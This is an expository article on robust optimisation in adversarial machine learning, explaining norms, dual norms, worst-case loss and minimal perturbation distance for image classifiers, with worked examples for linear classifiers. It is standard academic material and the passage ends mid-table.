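# Robust optimisation for adversarial machine learning: minimising worst-case loss and maximising minimal perturbation distance

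## Classifiers, perturbations and norms

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Much of it concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to the name of the animal in it or an email to "spam" or "not spam". In the early 2010s researchers found that neural networks with excellent accuracy on ordinary images could misclassify images that someone had deliberately altered very slightly. One family of defences uses robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics about decisions that hold up under the worst conditions considered. A defender can train the classifier so that the worst allowed alteration does as little harm as possible, or so that the smallest alteration that causes an error is as large as possible. Both approaches depend on how the defender chooses to measure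 the size of an alteration.

### Scores, boundaries and loss

A classifier takes numbers as input. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the common convention for images, in which a greyscale picture with n pixels becomes a list x of n brightness values, each between 0 and 1, and a colour picture has three such values per pixel. A neural network passes this list through layers of arithmetic and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest number. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "panda", "gibbon" and "ostrich" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the answer is "panda".

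Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, which meet at the decision boundary, where the two highest scores tie. If the scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, the boundary between two classes is flat (a straight line for a two-pixel image, a plane for three pixels), but in a neural network it can curve. The logit margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right and zero on the boundary, but it does not directly give the distance from the image to the boundary.

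Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. Neural networks usually use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the true class. In the example above, it is 0.41 if the picture really shows a panda and 1.41 if it shows a gibbon. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal constants, in small steps that lower the average loss over a set of labelled examples. This average serves as an estimate of the risk, which is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that this method has been very successful at producing classifiers with low risk, but that these classifiers often fail to withstand deliberate manipulation. A classifier can have low risk and still fail in this way because the risk is an average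 over naturally occurring inputs, and a manipulated input may not be one of these.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The perturbation, usually written δ, is the altered input minus the original.

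The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took the photograph, which the network GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. They then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased it. On GoogLeNet's input scale, this is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The network labelled the new one "gibbon". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the panda to introduce the subject.

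Such a perturbation is harmful mostly because of its direction. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel made a simple classifier mislabel every altered digit. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet 51% of them still received the right label. A classifier can therefore do well on noisy images and remain easy to attack, because noise almost never points in the harmful direction that an attacker looks for.

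All this happens after training. The attacker changes the classifier's input and leaves the classifier unchanged, which is known as an evasion attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma et al., 2019) gives the example of a few pieces of tape on a stop sign that confuse a car's sign recogniser. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds false or modified samples to the training data so that training produces a faulty classifier. Xu and colleagues give the example of public collections of malware samples, to which an attacker can contribute. The two problems call for different defences, and the objectives compared here address evasion only.

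### Measuring a change

Calling a perturbation "small" requires a ruler. The standard rulers are norms. A norm gives every list of numbers (every vector) a length, under three rules: only the all-zero vector has length zero, doubling a vector doubles its length (and likewise for any other multiple), and the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. Three norms matter most here, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. All three come from one formula,

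‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ,

with p equal to 1 or 2, or with p growing without limit, in which case only the largest entry counts. Researchers also use a fourth measure, ℓ0, which counts the entries that are not zero.

If an attacker brightens the first pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.3, darkens the third by 0.4 and leaves the others alone, the perturbation is δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Meaning for an image |
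|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | count of non-zero entries | 2 | how many pixels change |
| ℓ1 | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 | total change over all pixels |
| ℓ2 | √(0.3² + 0.4²) | 0.5 | Euclidean, or straight-line, length |
| ℓ∞ | the larger of 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.4 | largest change to any one pixel |

Doubling the perturbation to (0.6, 0, −0.8, 0) doubles the last three results. The ℓ0 count stays at 2, which breaks the second rule, so ℓ0 is not a norm. Many papers, including Carlini and Wagner's, still loosely call it one. Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so ℓ0 also requires a choice about how to count them. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three values differs.

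Different norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Suppose one attacker changes a single pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST image by 0.5, which leaves a visible dot, and another changes every pixel by 0.01, which is invisible. The first change is smaller under ℓ0 (1 against 784) and ℓ1 (0.5 against 7.84), but larger under ℓ2 (0.5 against 0.28) and ℓ∞ (0.5 against 0.01). Which change is more important to defend against depends on the attacker. Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person, and they decline to say which one is best.

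Published perturbation sizes can also be in different units. Szegedy and colleagues, for instance, divide the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the square root, so their figure of 0.06 on an MNIST image corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

Given a norm, the ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all images within distance ε of it. If images have only two pixels, each image is a point in the plane and the balls are easy to draw. The ℓ2 ball is a disc. The ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, because each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the other. The ℓ1 ball is a diamond, because the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most ε. For the same ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square. All three boundaries meet at the four points where one pixel changes by ε and the other stays the same.

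Away from those points they differ, and the difference grows with the number of pixels. A corner of the two-pixel square lies at a Euclidean distance of √2 times ε from the centre. With n pixels the factor is √n, which is 28 for MNIST. An attacker limited to an ℓ∞ ball can therefore make perturbations with a much larger Euclidean norm than one limited to an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, and a claim that a classifier resists "perturbations up to 0.1" means little unless it specifies the norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes both the norm and the radius in the definition of an adversarial example.

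### Dual norms

Each norm has a partner, the dual norm, which answers a question any attacker would ask. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w. A perturbation δ then shifts the score by the inner product w·δ: multiply each weight by the change to its pixel and add up the results. How far can a perturbation of size one shift the score? The answer is the dual norm of w:

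‖w‖∗ = the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

With two pixels and weights w = (3, −4), the three cases are quick to work out.

- If the attacker's limit is in ℓ∞, each pixel may move by up to 1 independently. The best choice is (1, −1), a corner of the square, and the score rises by 3 + 4 = 7. That is the ℓ1 norm of w.
- If the limit is in ℓ1, the pixels share the budget, and the attacker does best to spend all of it on the pixel with the heaviest weight. The choice (0, −1), a corner of the diamond, raises the score by 4, the ℓ∞ norm of w.
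- If the limit is in ℓ2, the best perturbation points the same way as w itself. It is (0.6, −0.8), and the score rises by 5, the ℓ2 norm of w.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. El Ghaoui notes in *Hyper-Textbook* that taking the dual of any norm twice gives back the original norm. If the attacker's budget is ε instead of one, the largest shift is ε times the dual norm.

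This calculation largely explains the panda example. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the score shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If those absolute values average m over n pixels, the shift is εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this shift grows in proportion to n while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε, so thousands of changes that are each too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. This is exact for a weighted sum, but extending it to neural networks relies on the hypothesis that they behave linearly enough near a given input for the same sum to do damage. The panda perturbation tested this hypothesis, since Goodfellow and colleagues built it with the same rule, replacing each pixel's weight with the slope of the loss at that pixel.

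### Deciding for the worst case

Robust optimisation predates adversarial machine learning. It deals with decisions whose outcomes depend on conditions the decision-maker does not control. The uncertainty set is the list or range of conditions that could arise. The decision-maker finds the worst outcome of each possible decision over the whole set, then picks the decision whose worst outcome is the least bad.

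A traveller can take one of two roads to an airport. The motorway takes 30 minutes when it is clear and 90 when it is jammed. The back road takes 50 minutes, or 55 when the motorway is jammed. If jams happen one day in ten, the motorway averages 36 minutes and the back road 50.5, so the motorway is better on average. The worst cases are 90 and 55 minutes, so the back road is the robust choice. To make the robust choice, the traveller needs to know that jams can occur, but not how often. That choice adds about a quarter of an hour to the average trip. It also depends entirely on the uncertainty set, which is the set of conditions the traveller allows for. If the set excludes jams, the motorway becomes the robust choice. Adding a landslide on the back road could also change the choice.

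The statistician Abraham Wald developed the principle in work published between 1939 and 1950. He took the idea from game theory and treated the choice as a game against an opponent who already knows the decision and picks the most damaging condition available. This can be close to a literal description of an attack on a classifier, because the attacker moves second and may have a copy of the model to study. Mądry and colleagues place their own method in this tradition. In their method, the decision is the choice of the network's parameters, the objective function is the loss, and the uncertainty set is the perturbation set, which contains the changes an attacker may make to an input.

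Robust optimisation can also score a decision by starting from a requirement instead of a set. The score is how far conditions can drift from normal before the decision stops meeting the requirement, and the best decision is the one that tolerates the most drift. Suppose a jam that adds s minutes to the motorway adds s/12 to the back road, which fits the times above. A traveller with 70 minutes for the trip can tolerate a 40-minute jam on the motorway and a 240-minute one on the back road, so the back road wins by this test too. With only 45 minutes, the traveller can tolerate a 15-minute jam on the motorway, but the back road is too slow even on a clear day. The motorway then wins, although the back road still has the better worst case over jams of up to an hour. For a classifier, the requirement is a correct label, and the tolerated drift is the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified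 one.

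## The two objectives and what each must know about the attacker

The traveller's two tests, the worst delay over a set of conditions and the amount of drift a plan can absorb, correspond to two training objectives for classifiers. In both, the defender first sets the network's parameters, and the attacker then chooses a change to each input. Under the first objective, the attacker does as much harm as possible with a change of limited size. Under the second, the attacker looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

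### Minimising the worst-case loss

Mądry and colleagues state the worst-case objective as

minimise over θ: E [ max of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ].

Here x is an input, y is its true label, δ is the perturbation the attacker adds, θ (theta) is all the network's parameters, L is the loss, and S is the perturbation set. In the inner problem, θ and one labelled input are fixed, and the attacker looks for the δ in S that gives the highest loss. E is the expected value over labelled inputs from the natural source, so everything after the colon is the average worst loss, or adversarial risk. Training is the outer problem of finding the θ that minimises this average. If S contains only the zero change, adversarial risk equals ordinary risk. In most work on images, S is a ball (‖δ‖ ≤ ε).

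If the worst-case loss on an input is low, the loss is low for every perturbation in S, including untried ones. When the worst-case cross-entropy loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the model classifies the input correctly under every allowed perturbation, because the softmax value of the true class stays above one half and no other class can exceed it. The converse does not hold, since softmax values of 0.4 for the true class and 0.3 for each of two others give a correct answer with a loss of 0.92. The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, because S may contain a worse perturbation than the one an attack algorithm finds.

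### Maximising the distance to an error

The distance objective is

maximise over θ: E [ min of ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the classifier mislabels x + δ ].

The quantity in brackets is the minimal perturbation distance of x, written d(x). It is zero if the classifier already mislabels x. The formula contains no loss and no radius.

The parameters θ enter the distance objective through its condition, because they determine which altered inputs the classifier mislabels. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *MMA Training* that this complicates training. Each update of θ changes the set of perturbations over which the distance objective takes its minimum, whereas S stays fixed. Their max-margin method avoids this difficulty by lowering the loss at the nearest mislabelled point.

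### First statements

The attacker's half of the distance objective came first. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem of finding the smallest change to an image, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen label, adjusting the weight until the attack worked.

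Szegedy and colleagues also averaged the resulting distances to score whole classifiers, and on MNIST the scores did not follow accuracy. A linear classifier with a very strong weight penalty mislabelled 20% of the test digits, but making it fail on every training image required an average distortion of 0.14 per pixel. A small neural network mislabelled only 1.64% of the test digits, but required an average distortion of only 0.058. They used the average distance as a measurement and did not train classifiers to maximise it.

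Researchers developed the min-max training problem over the next few years. Goodfellow and colleagues discussed a version of it in 2014, mainly for logistic regression, a linear method. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, credit that discussion and state the problem for general networks, losses and norms as minimising the sum, over the training examples, of the highest loss within a given distance of each. To solve the inner problem of finding the highest loss, they treated the network as linear near each input. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban published another version in the same month, in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. Mądry and colleagues (2017) used a general set S, replaced the sum with an expected value, and searched for the highest loss in many small steps.

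In their 2019 review, Xu and colleagues write that work on robust optimisation against adversarial examples mainly either minimises the average adversarial loss or maximises the average minimal perturbation distance. All the adversarial training methods they review minimise the loss. They return to distance when they discuss verification, where an algorithm called Reluplex can compute the minimal perturbation distance d(x) exactly for a given network.

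### How the objectives are related

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which is the 0–1 loss. The worst loss over S is then 1 if S contains any perturbation that causes an error, and 0 otherwise. If S is the ball of radius ε, it contains such a perturbation exactly when the smallest one has a size of at most ε. (This counts a tie between the two highest scores as an error.) It follows that

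adversarial risk at ε = the share of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε,

robust accuracy at ε = the share of inputs with d(x) > ε.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) calls the share of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε the adversarial frequency. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calculates robust accuracy as the share with d(x) > ε. Knowing d(x) for every input is therefore enough to calculate the robust accuracy at every radius ε. The curve of robust accuracy against ε starts near the ordinary accuracy and never rises. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes similar plots, with error in place of accuracy.

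The average distance is the area under this curve. Take a single input with d(x) = 0.3 and let ε grow from zero. The input counts as correct until ε reaches 0.3 and as an error from there on. Its own accuracy curve is a bar of height 1 and length 0.3, so the area is 0.3. If the plot stops at some radius d_max, the area is d(x) or d_max, whichever is smaller. Averaging over all inputs gives

the average of min(d(x), d_max) = the area under the robust-accuracy curve from ε = 0 to ε = d_max.

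With the 0–1 loss, minimising the worst-case loss is the same as maximising robust accuracy at one radius. Maximising the average distance capped at d_max is the same as maximising the average robust accuracy over all radii from 0 to d_max, because the average capped distance equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius up to d_max.

The choice of objective can change which classifier ranks higher. Suppose classifiers A and B both label four test inputs correctly, with the distances shown in the first row.

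| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal distances | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Average distance | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average distance, capped at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A is better at ε = 0.3 and B is better at ε = 1. B also has the higher average distance. Its curve stays at 100% up to 0.1 and at 50% from there to 1.5, so the area under it is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. With a cap of 0.5, B's two large distances count as 0.5 each and A has the higher average. The ranking changes at a cap of 0.9, where both classifiers average 0.5.

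B's advantage comes entirely from two inputs that are very hard to attack. Its other two fail at a change of 0.1, so the extra distance on the first two doesn't help a defender who expects changes of around 0.3. Neither set of distances makes its classifier more robust in general, and the same can happen on a larger scale. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) states that for any two lists of radii with none in common, there are a data source and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every radius on the first list and the other is better at every radius on the second.

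Bastani and colleagues split the information differently. Next to the adversarial frequency they define an adversarial severity, the average distance among only those inputs with d(x) ≤ ε. At ε = 0.5, B has a frequency of 50% and a severity of 0.1, so it fails on half the inputs and fails badly there. A has a frequency of 100% and a severity of 0.5, so it fails everywhere but only just. The capped average combines the two figures:

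capped average = frequency × severity + (1 − frequency) × ε.

For B this gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, as in the table. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases and use severity to distinguish between networks with similar frequencies. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) later used "adversarial severity" in a different sense, for the average distance without any threshold.

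All of this is exact for the 0–1 loss, but networks are not trained on that loss. A tiny change to θ usually changes no labels, so the 0–1 loss gives training no direction. Cross-entropy does, but it is less closely tied to distance. It grows without limit as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an input that the attacker can push far into the wrong region counts more than one that barely crosses the boundary. Minimising worst-case cross-entropy at radius ε therefore does not necessarily maximise robust accuracy at ε.

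### What the defender must settle before training

Xu and colleagues write that a defender using robust optimisation should have prior knowledge of the potential attack and then build a classifier that is safe against that specific attack. For images, this knowledge consists of five assumptions.

| Assumption | Worst-case loss | Minimal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | determines what S contains | determines which changes count |
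| Norm | gives the ball its shape | determines which error is nearest |
| Largest size | the radius ε | absent from the formula, but a cap in practice |
| Valid inputs | remove impossible images from S | rule out impossible images as the nearest error |
| Unchanged true label | must hold throughout S | must hold as far out as training rewards distance |

As written, both formulas describe an attacker who adds something to the pixel values. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees doesn't change what object a person sees in it, but can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, so it counts as a huge perturbation in every norm discussed so far. A defender who cares about rotations can include them in S or measure distance by the angle, but either way has to think of this kind of change beforehand. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*,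 write both attack problems with a general distance in place of a norm, and note that researchers have used other distances to describe visually realistic changes. For spam and malware, it can be hard to find any norm that describes what an attacker can do.

Maximising the distance to the nearest error requires no fixed radius, but it still requires a norm. One of two changes may be smaller in ℓ1 and the other smaller in ℓ∞, so the choice of norm can determine which error is nearest and therefore which error the defender works on.

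Valid ranges matter because a pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1. If a pixel is at 0.9 and ε is 0.3, the attacker can lower it to 0.6 but can raise it only to 1. Szegedy and colleagues included this condition from the start. A defender who leaves it out allows the attacker pixel values that no image file can hold, so the calculated distance is either correct or too short. This error never overstates robustness, but it makes the defender train against attacks that cannot happen.

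Both formulas also assume, less visibly, that the label y of the original x stays correct whatever δ is. If S is large enough that some handwritten 3 can be perturbed into a genuine 7, the worst-case objective penalises the network for classifying that image as a 7. The distance objective gives a larger d(x) to a classifier that still answers "3" after the image has become a 7.

The radius is the assumption defenders find hardest to justify. Huang and colleagues treat it as a setting that needs tuning. Ding and colleagues call the usual choice arbitrary because it rests on a guess about which changes people won't notice, and they cite work showing that common radii allow noticeable changes. They argue that a radius that is too small leaves the network easy to attack, while one that is too large reduces accuracy. They add that a single radius is unlikely to suit every input, because some images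 are much closer to being ambiguous than others.

The distance objective formally avoids this choice, but its uncapped average can rank a useless classifier above useful ones. If cats and dogs are equally common, a classifier that always answers "cat" is wrong on every dog, so every dog has distance zero. No perturbation can make it mislabel a cat, so every cat has infinite distance, and the average is infinite. It therefore beats every useful classifier that an attacker can fool on every image. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, similarly remark that a constant classifier has poor accuracy but is perfectly robust by their own measure, the average change needed to flip whatever answer the classifier gives.

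Capping the distance makes the useless classifier's average finite, but the cap must be low enough to rank the useful classifier above it. Suppose the useful classifier labels every cat and dog correctly, with a distance of 0.3 each time. With a cap of 1, the useless classifier averages 0.5 and still ranks higher. With a cap of 0.5, it averages 0.25 and ranks lower. The radius ε in the worst-case objective also affects the ranking. At ε = 0.4, the useless classifier has a robust accuracy of 50% and the useful one has 0%. At ε = 0.2, the useless classifier still has 50%, but the useful one has 100%. With either objective, the defender has to judge how much robustness is realistic for the task.

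Ding and colleagues cap the distance at d_max and treat misclassified inputs separately. For each correctly classified training input, they penalise the shortfall max(0, d_max − d(x)), so an input whose distance has reached the cap no longer affects training. For each misclassified input, they use an ordinary classification loss. They need this loss because a misclassified input has distance zero, which generally stays at zero when θ changes slightly, so training on distance alone would not correct the mistake. The loss also penalises a classifier that always gives the same answer.

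Both objectives also average over natural inputs, which assumes that the attacker must start from a typical one. An attacker who can choose among many starting images will pick the most vulnerable. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the margin of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, is traditionally defined as the smallest distance over all training points instead of the average. By that standard A, with a smallest distance of 0.5, is better than B, with 0.1.

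### What the attacker knows about the model

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the network, independently of how much they may change the input. Xu and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have the network's architecture, parameters and gradients, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. They consider black-box attacks more practical, since companies usually keep their parameters private. An intermediate kind of attacker has access to the network for a while, trains a second program to produce adversarial examples, and then no longer needs the network.

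Neither objective includes a term for what the attacker knows. The maximum runs over every δ in S and the minimum over every δ that causes an error, whether or not a real attacker could find it. Both formulas therefore describe an attacker with complete information and unlimited computing power. A less informed attacker has to choose from the same perturbations and can do no more damage, so a model that is robust against a white-box attacker is also robust against a black-box attacker with the same limits on changes. Robustness against a black-box attacker does not guarantee robustness against a white-box one. For example, some defences hide the gradients that most attack algorithms follow. Xu and colleagues conclude that such defences can confuse an attacker but cannot remove the adversarial examples. Hiding the gradients makes the nearest error harder to find without increasing d(x).

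In practice the attacker's computing power still matters, because nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues compare their position to modern cryptography's, which protects against attackers with realistic computing power rather than all conceivable ones. Their experiments support a claim about attackers who rely on gradients. They acknowledge that S could still contain isolated perturbations with a much higher loss that such attackers do not find.

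### Justifying the norm and the radius

According to Fawzi and colleagues, the defender should pick a norm and a size η (eta) such that a human observer would put every image within η of x in the same class as x. This region depends on the images and human judgement, not on any classifier. If a classifier's prediction changes anywhere inside the region, the classifier is not robust at x.

η is difficult to find, and Fawzi and colleagues compare three attempts. Szegedy and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm without deriving a size, and in effect judged by eye that distortions of up to about 0.1 per pixel were small. Goodfellow and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm and argued that a change smaller than one step of an 8-bit image file, or 1/255 of the brightness range, cannot alter what the picture shows. For MNIST they used a much larger size in practice, since almost every pixel is close to either black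 or white. Fawzi and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance from each training image to the nearest training image of the other class, took the average, and set η to a tenth of it. This method adjusts to the data, but the factor of ten is a convention. They describe all three choices as stand-ins for what people perceive.

Goodfellow argued in 2015 that ℓ∞ was a better norm than ℓ2. An ℓ2 ball of radius 3.96 on MNIST can contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7, so it allows real changes of class. Goodfellow divided 3.96 by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, and found that the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.14 blocked the changes of class he had tried. Fawzi and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair. The ℓ∞ ball lies entirely inside the ℓ2 ball and takes up a vanishingly small part of its volume, so it was bound to contain fewer problematic images.

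Fawzi and colleagues propose comparing balls of equal volume as a fairer test. For images with many pixels, an ℓ∞ ball of radius r has about the same volume as an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.48 × r × √n, where n is the number of pixels. On MNIST, an ℓ2 radius of 3.96 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.3, roughly twice the radius Goodfellow had allowed. They still think ℓ∞ is probably the better choice for these nearly black-and-white digits.

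Their counterexample is a small set of drawings of a basketball, a football and an umbrella, in which no pixel differs by more than 0.11 between any two drawings. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.11 around the basketball contains both the football and the umbrella, so it can't serve as a region where the class stays the same. The ℓ2 ball of equal volume excludes both. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the right norm depends strongly on the application. Mądry and colleagues, who used the ℓ∞ ball in their experiments, say that S should capture how similar two images look, and they call for research on more comprehensive notions of similarity.

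Some radii are too large regardless of what people perceive. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, because brightness values lie between 0 and 1 and are never more than 0.5 from the middle. The same grey image is then in every input's perturbation set, and the classifier can give it only one label. With ten equally common classes, that label is wrong for nine inputs out of ten, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues use this to question a result by Shaham and colleagues, who had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 against the one-step attack behind the panda example. Since 70% is above the limit, the attack must have missed perturbations that would have fooled the classifier.

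The grey image also limits the distance objective. In ℓ∞, d(x) can exceed 0.5 only for inputs of the one class that the classifier assigns to grey. In ℓ2 the grey image is a much weaker constraint, since it can be up to 14 (0.5 × 28) from an MNIST digit. The distance between digits of different classes sets a much tighter limit. If a 3 and a 7 are 3.96 apart, the image halfway between them is 1.98 from each, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. That digit has a minimal distance of at most 1.98, however the defender trained the classifier.

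## Exact results for linear classifiers: how the norm fixes the defence

A two-class linear classifier, unlike a large neural network, has short formulas for both the worst-case loss and the distance to the nearest error. Both formulas contain the dual norm of the classifier's weights, and they show exactly how the attacker's norm changes which classifier a defender should choose.

### Distance and worst-case loss

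Let the label y be +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b, where x is the input, w contains a weight for each feature (each pixel, for an image), and b is a constant. Its prediction is the sign of the score. The signed score, y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct and plays the same role as the logit margin.

To cause an error on a correctly labelled input, an attacker has to move the score by |w·x + b|, which brings it to zero. A perturbation of size r can move the score by at most r times the dual norm of w. The smallest perturbation that causes an error therefore has size

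d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) base their definition of margin on this ratio in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. For the weights (3, −4) used earlier, the dual norms are 7, 5 and 4 under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. If b is zero, the input (1, 0) has a score of 3, so its distances are 3/7, 3/5 and 3/4, or about 0.43, 0.6 and 0.75. The ℓ∞ attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second by about 0.43 each, so the weighted features cancel and the score becomes zero. The formula ignores the features' valid ranges, so it can understate the distance.

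The worst-case loss follows from the same calculation. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), which is zero once the signed score reaches 1 and rises in a straight line below that. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove that for any loss that falls as the signed score rises, the attacker does best by simply pushing the signed score down as far as possible. With radius ε that is a drop of ε‖w‖∗, so the worst-case hinge loss is

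max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖∗).

The perturbation that achieves it depends on w and y but not on x, so the same perturbation is the worst for every input in a class.

This loss is zero exactly when the classifier is right and d(x) is at least ε + 1/‖w‖∗. Zero loss on an input therefore guarantees a distance larger than the radius ε, but the extra 1/‖w‖∗ shrinks as the weights grow.

The extra term ε‖w‖∗ penalises some weight vectors more than others. A single weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.1 have the same ℓ2 length, so the term is equal for both against an ℓ2 attacker. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the term is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is ten times larger for the hundred small weights. Against an ℓ1 attacker, it is ε times the largest absolute weight, which is ten times larger for the single weight. A defender who expects small changes to every feature should therefore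 rely on a few strong features, while one who expects large changes to a few features should spread the weight out. Researchers have tested this prediction on spam and PDF malware filters.

Because the term ε‖w‖∗ is inside the hinge, it has no effect on inputs that are far enough from the boundary. Khim and Loh note that one can instead add it to the average loss as a separate penalty, but this only gives an upper bound on the average worst-case loss. The bound is loose when a good robust classifier exists, because most inputs then have a worst-case loss of zero, but the bound still includes the full penalty.

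### One input under three norms

In a simple example, one class consists of the input x = (1, 0.2, …, 0.2), which has one strong feature and 99 weak ones, and the other class consists of its mirror image, −x. Classifier A uses only the first feature, with weights (1, 0, …, 0). Classifier B weights all the features equally, with weights (1, 1, …, 1). With b = 0, A gives x a score of 1 and B gives it a score of 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8.

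| Attack norm | Dual norm of A's weights | Dual norm of B's weights | Distance for A | Distance for B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.208 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2.08 | 2.23 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20.8 | 20.8 |

On the same data, classifier A is almost five times as robust as B in ℓ∞, but B is about twice as robust as A in ℓ2 and about twenty times as robust in ℓ1.

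The attacks show the reversal. An ℓ∞ attacker who lowers every feature by 0.208 turns each weak feature slightly negative, from 0.2 to −0.008. The 99 weak features then contribute −0.792 to B's score, which cancels the 0.792 left in the strong feature. A gives the weak features no weight, so its score is still 0.792. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 1 can reduce the strong feature to zero, which brings A to the boundary but leaves B with a score of 19.8.

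The last column of the table is the norm of x. An attacker can shrink x to the all-zero input, where every linear classifier with b = 0 has a tie, so no such classifier can have a minimal perturbation distance greater than this norm. A reaches this limit in ℓ∞ and B in ℓ1. In ℓ2 the best weights are proportional to x, so the strong feature's weight is five times that of each weak feature.

Some attackers fall outside this scheme. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, describes a model by Globerson and Roweis in which the attacker deletes a limited number of features. The attacker does the most damage by deleting the features that contribute most to the score of the particular input. The damage therefore depends on x as well as w and cannot be written as a norm of the weights.

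### Regularisation as a defence against a shared budget

Adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss is called regularisation. People used it long before adversarial examples, mainly to stop a classifier from fitting accidents of its training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that a regularised support vector machine is also the exact solution of a robust optimisation problem. In their problem, the attacker may perturb all the training examples, but the sizes of the perturbations must add up to at most c. If no linear classifier can label the whole training set correctly, then for every w and b

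the highest total hinge loss the attacker can cause = the ordinary total hinge loss + c‖w‖∗.

The proof relies on the data not being separable, which means every classifier gets at least one example wrong. That example is on the sloping part of the hinge, so using the whole attack budget on it raises the loss by exactly c‖w‖∗. Splitting the budget across examples can't raise the total loss further, because a share of the budget raises an example's loss by at most the same share of c‖w‖∗.

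This differs from the worst-case objective, where every example has its own perturbation budget. If the dual norm of the weights is 2, a perturbation of size 0.5 can lower a signed score by up to 1.

| Signed score | Ordinary hinge loss | Worst case, 0.5 shared by all | Worst case, 0.5 for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
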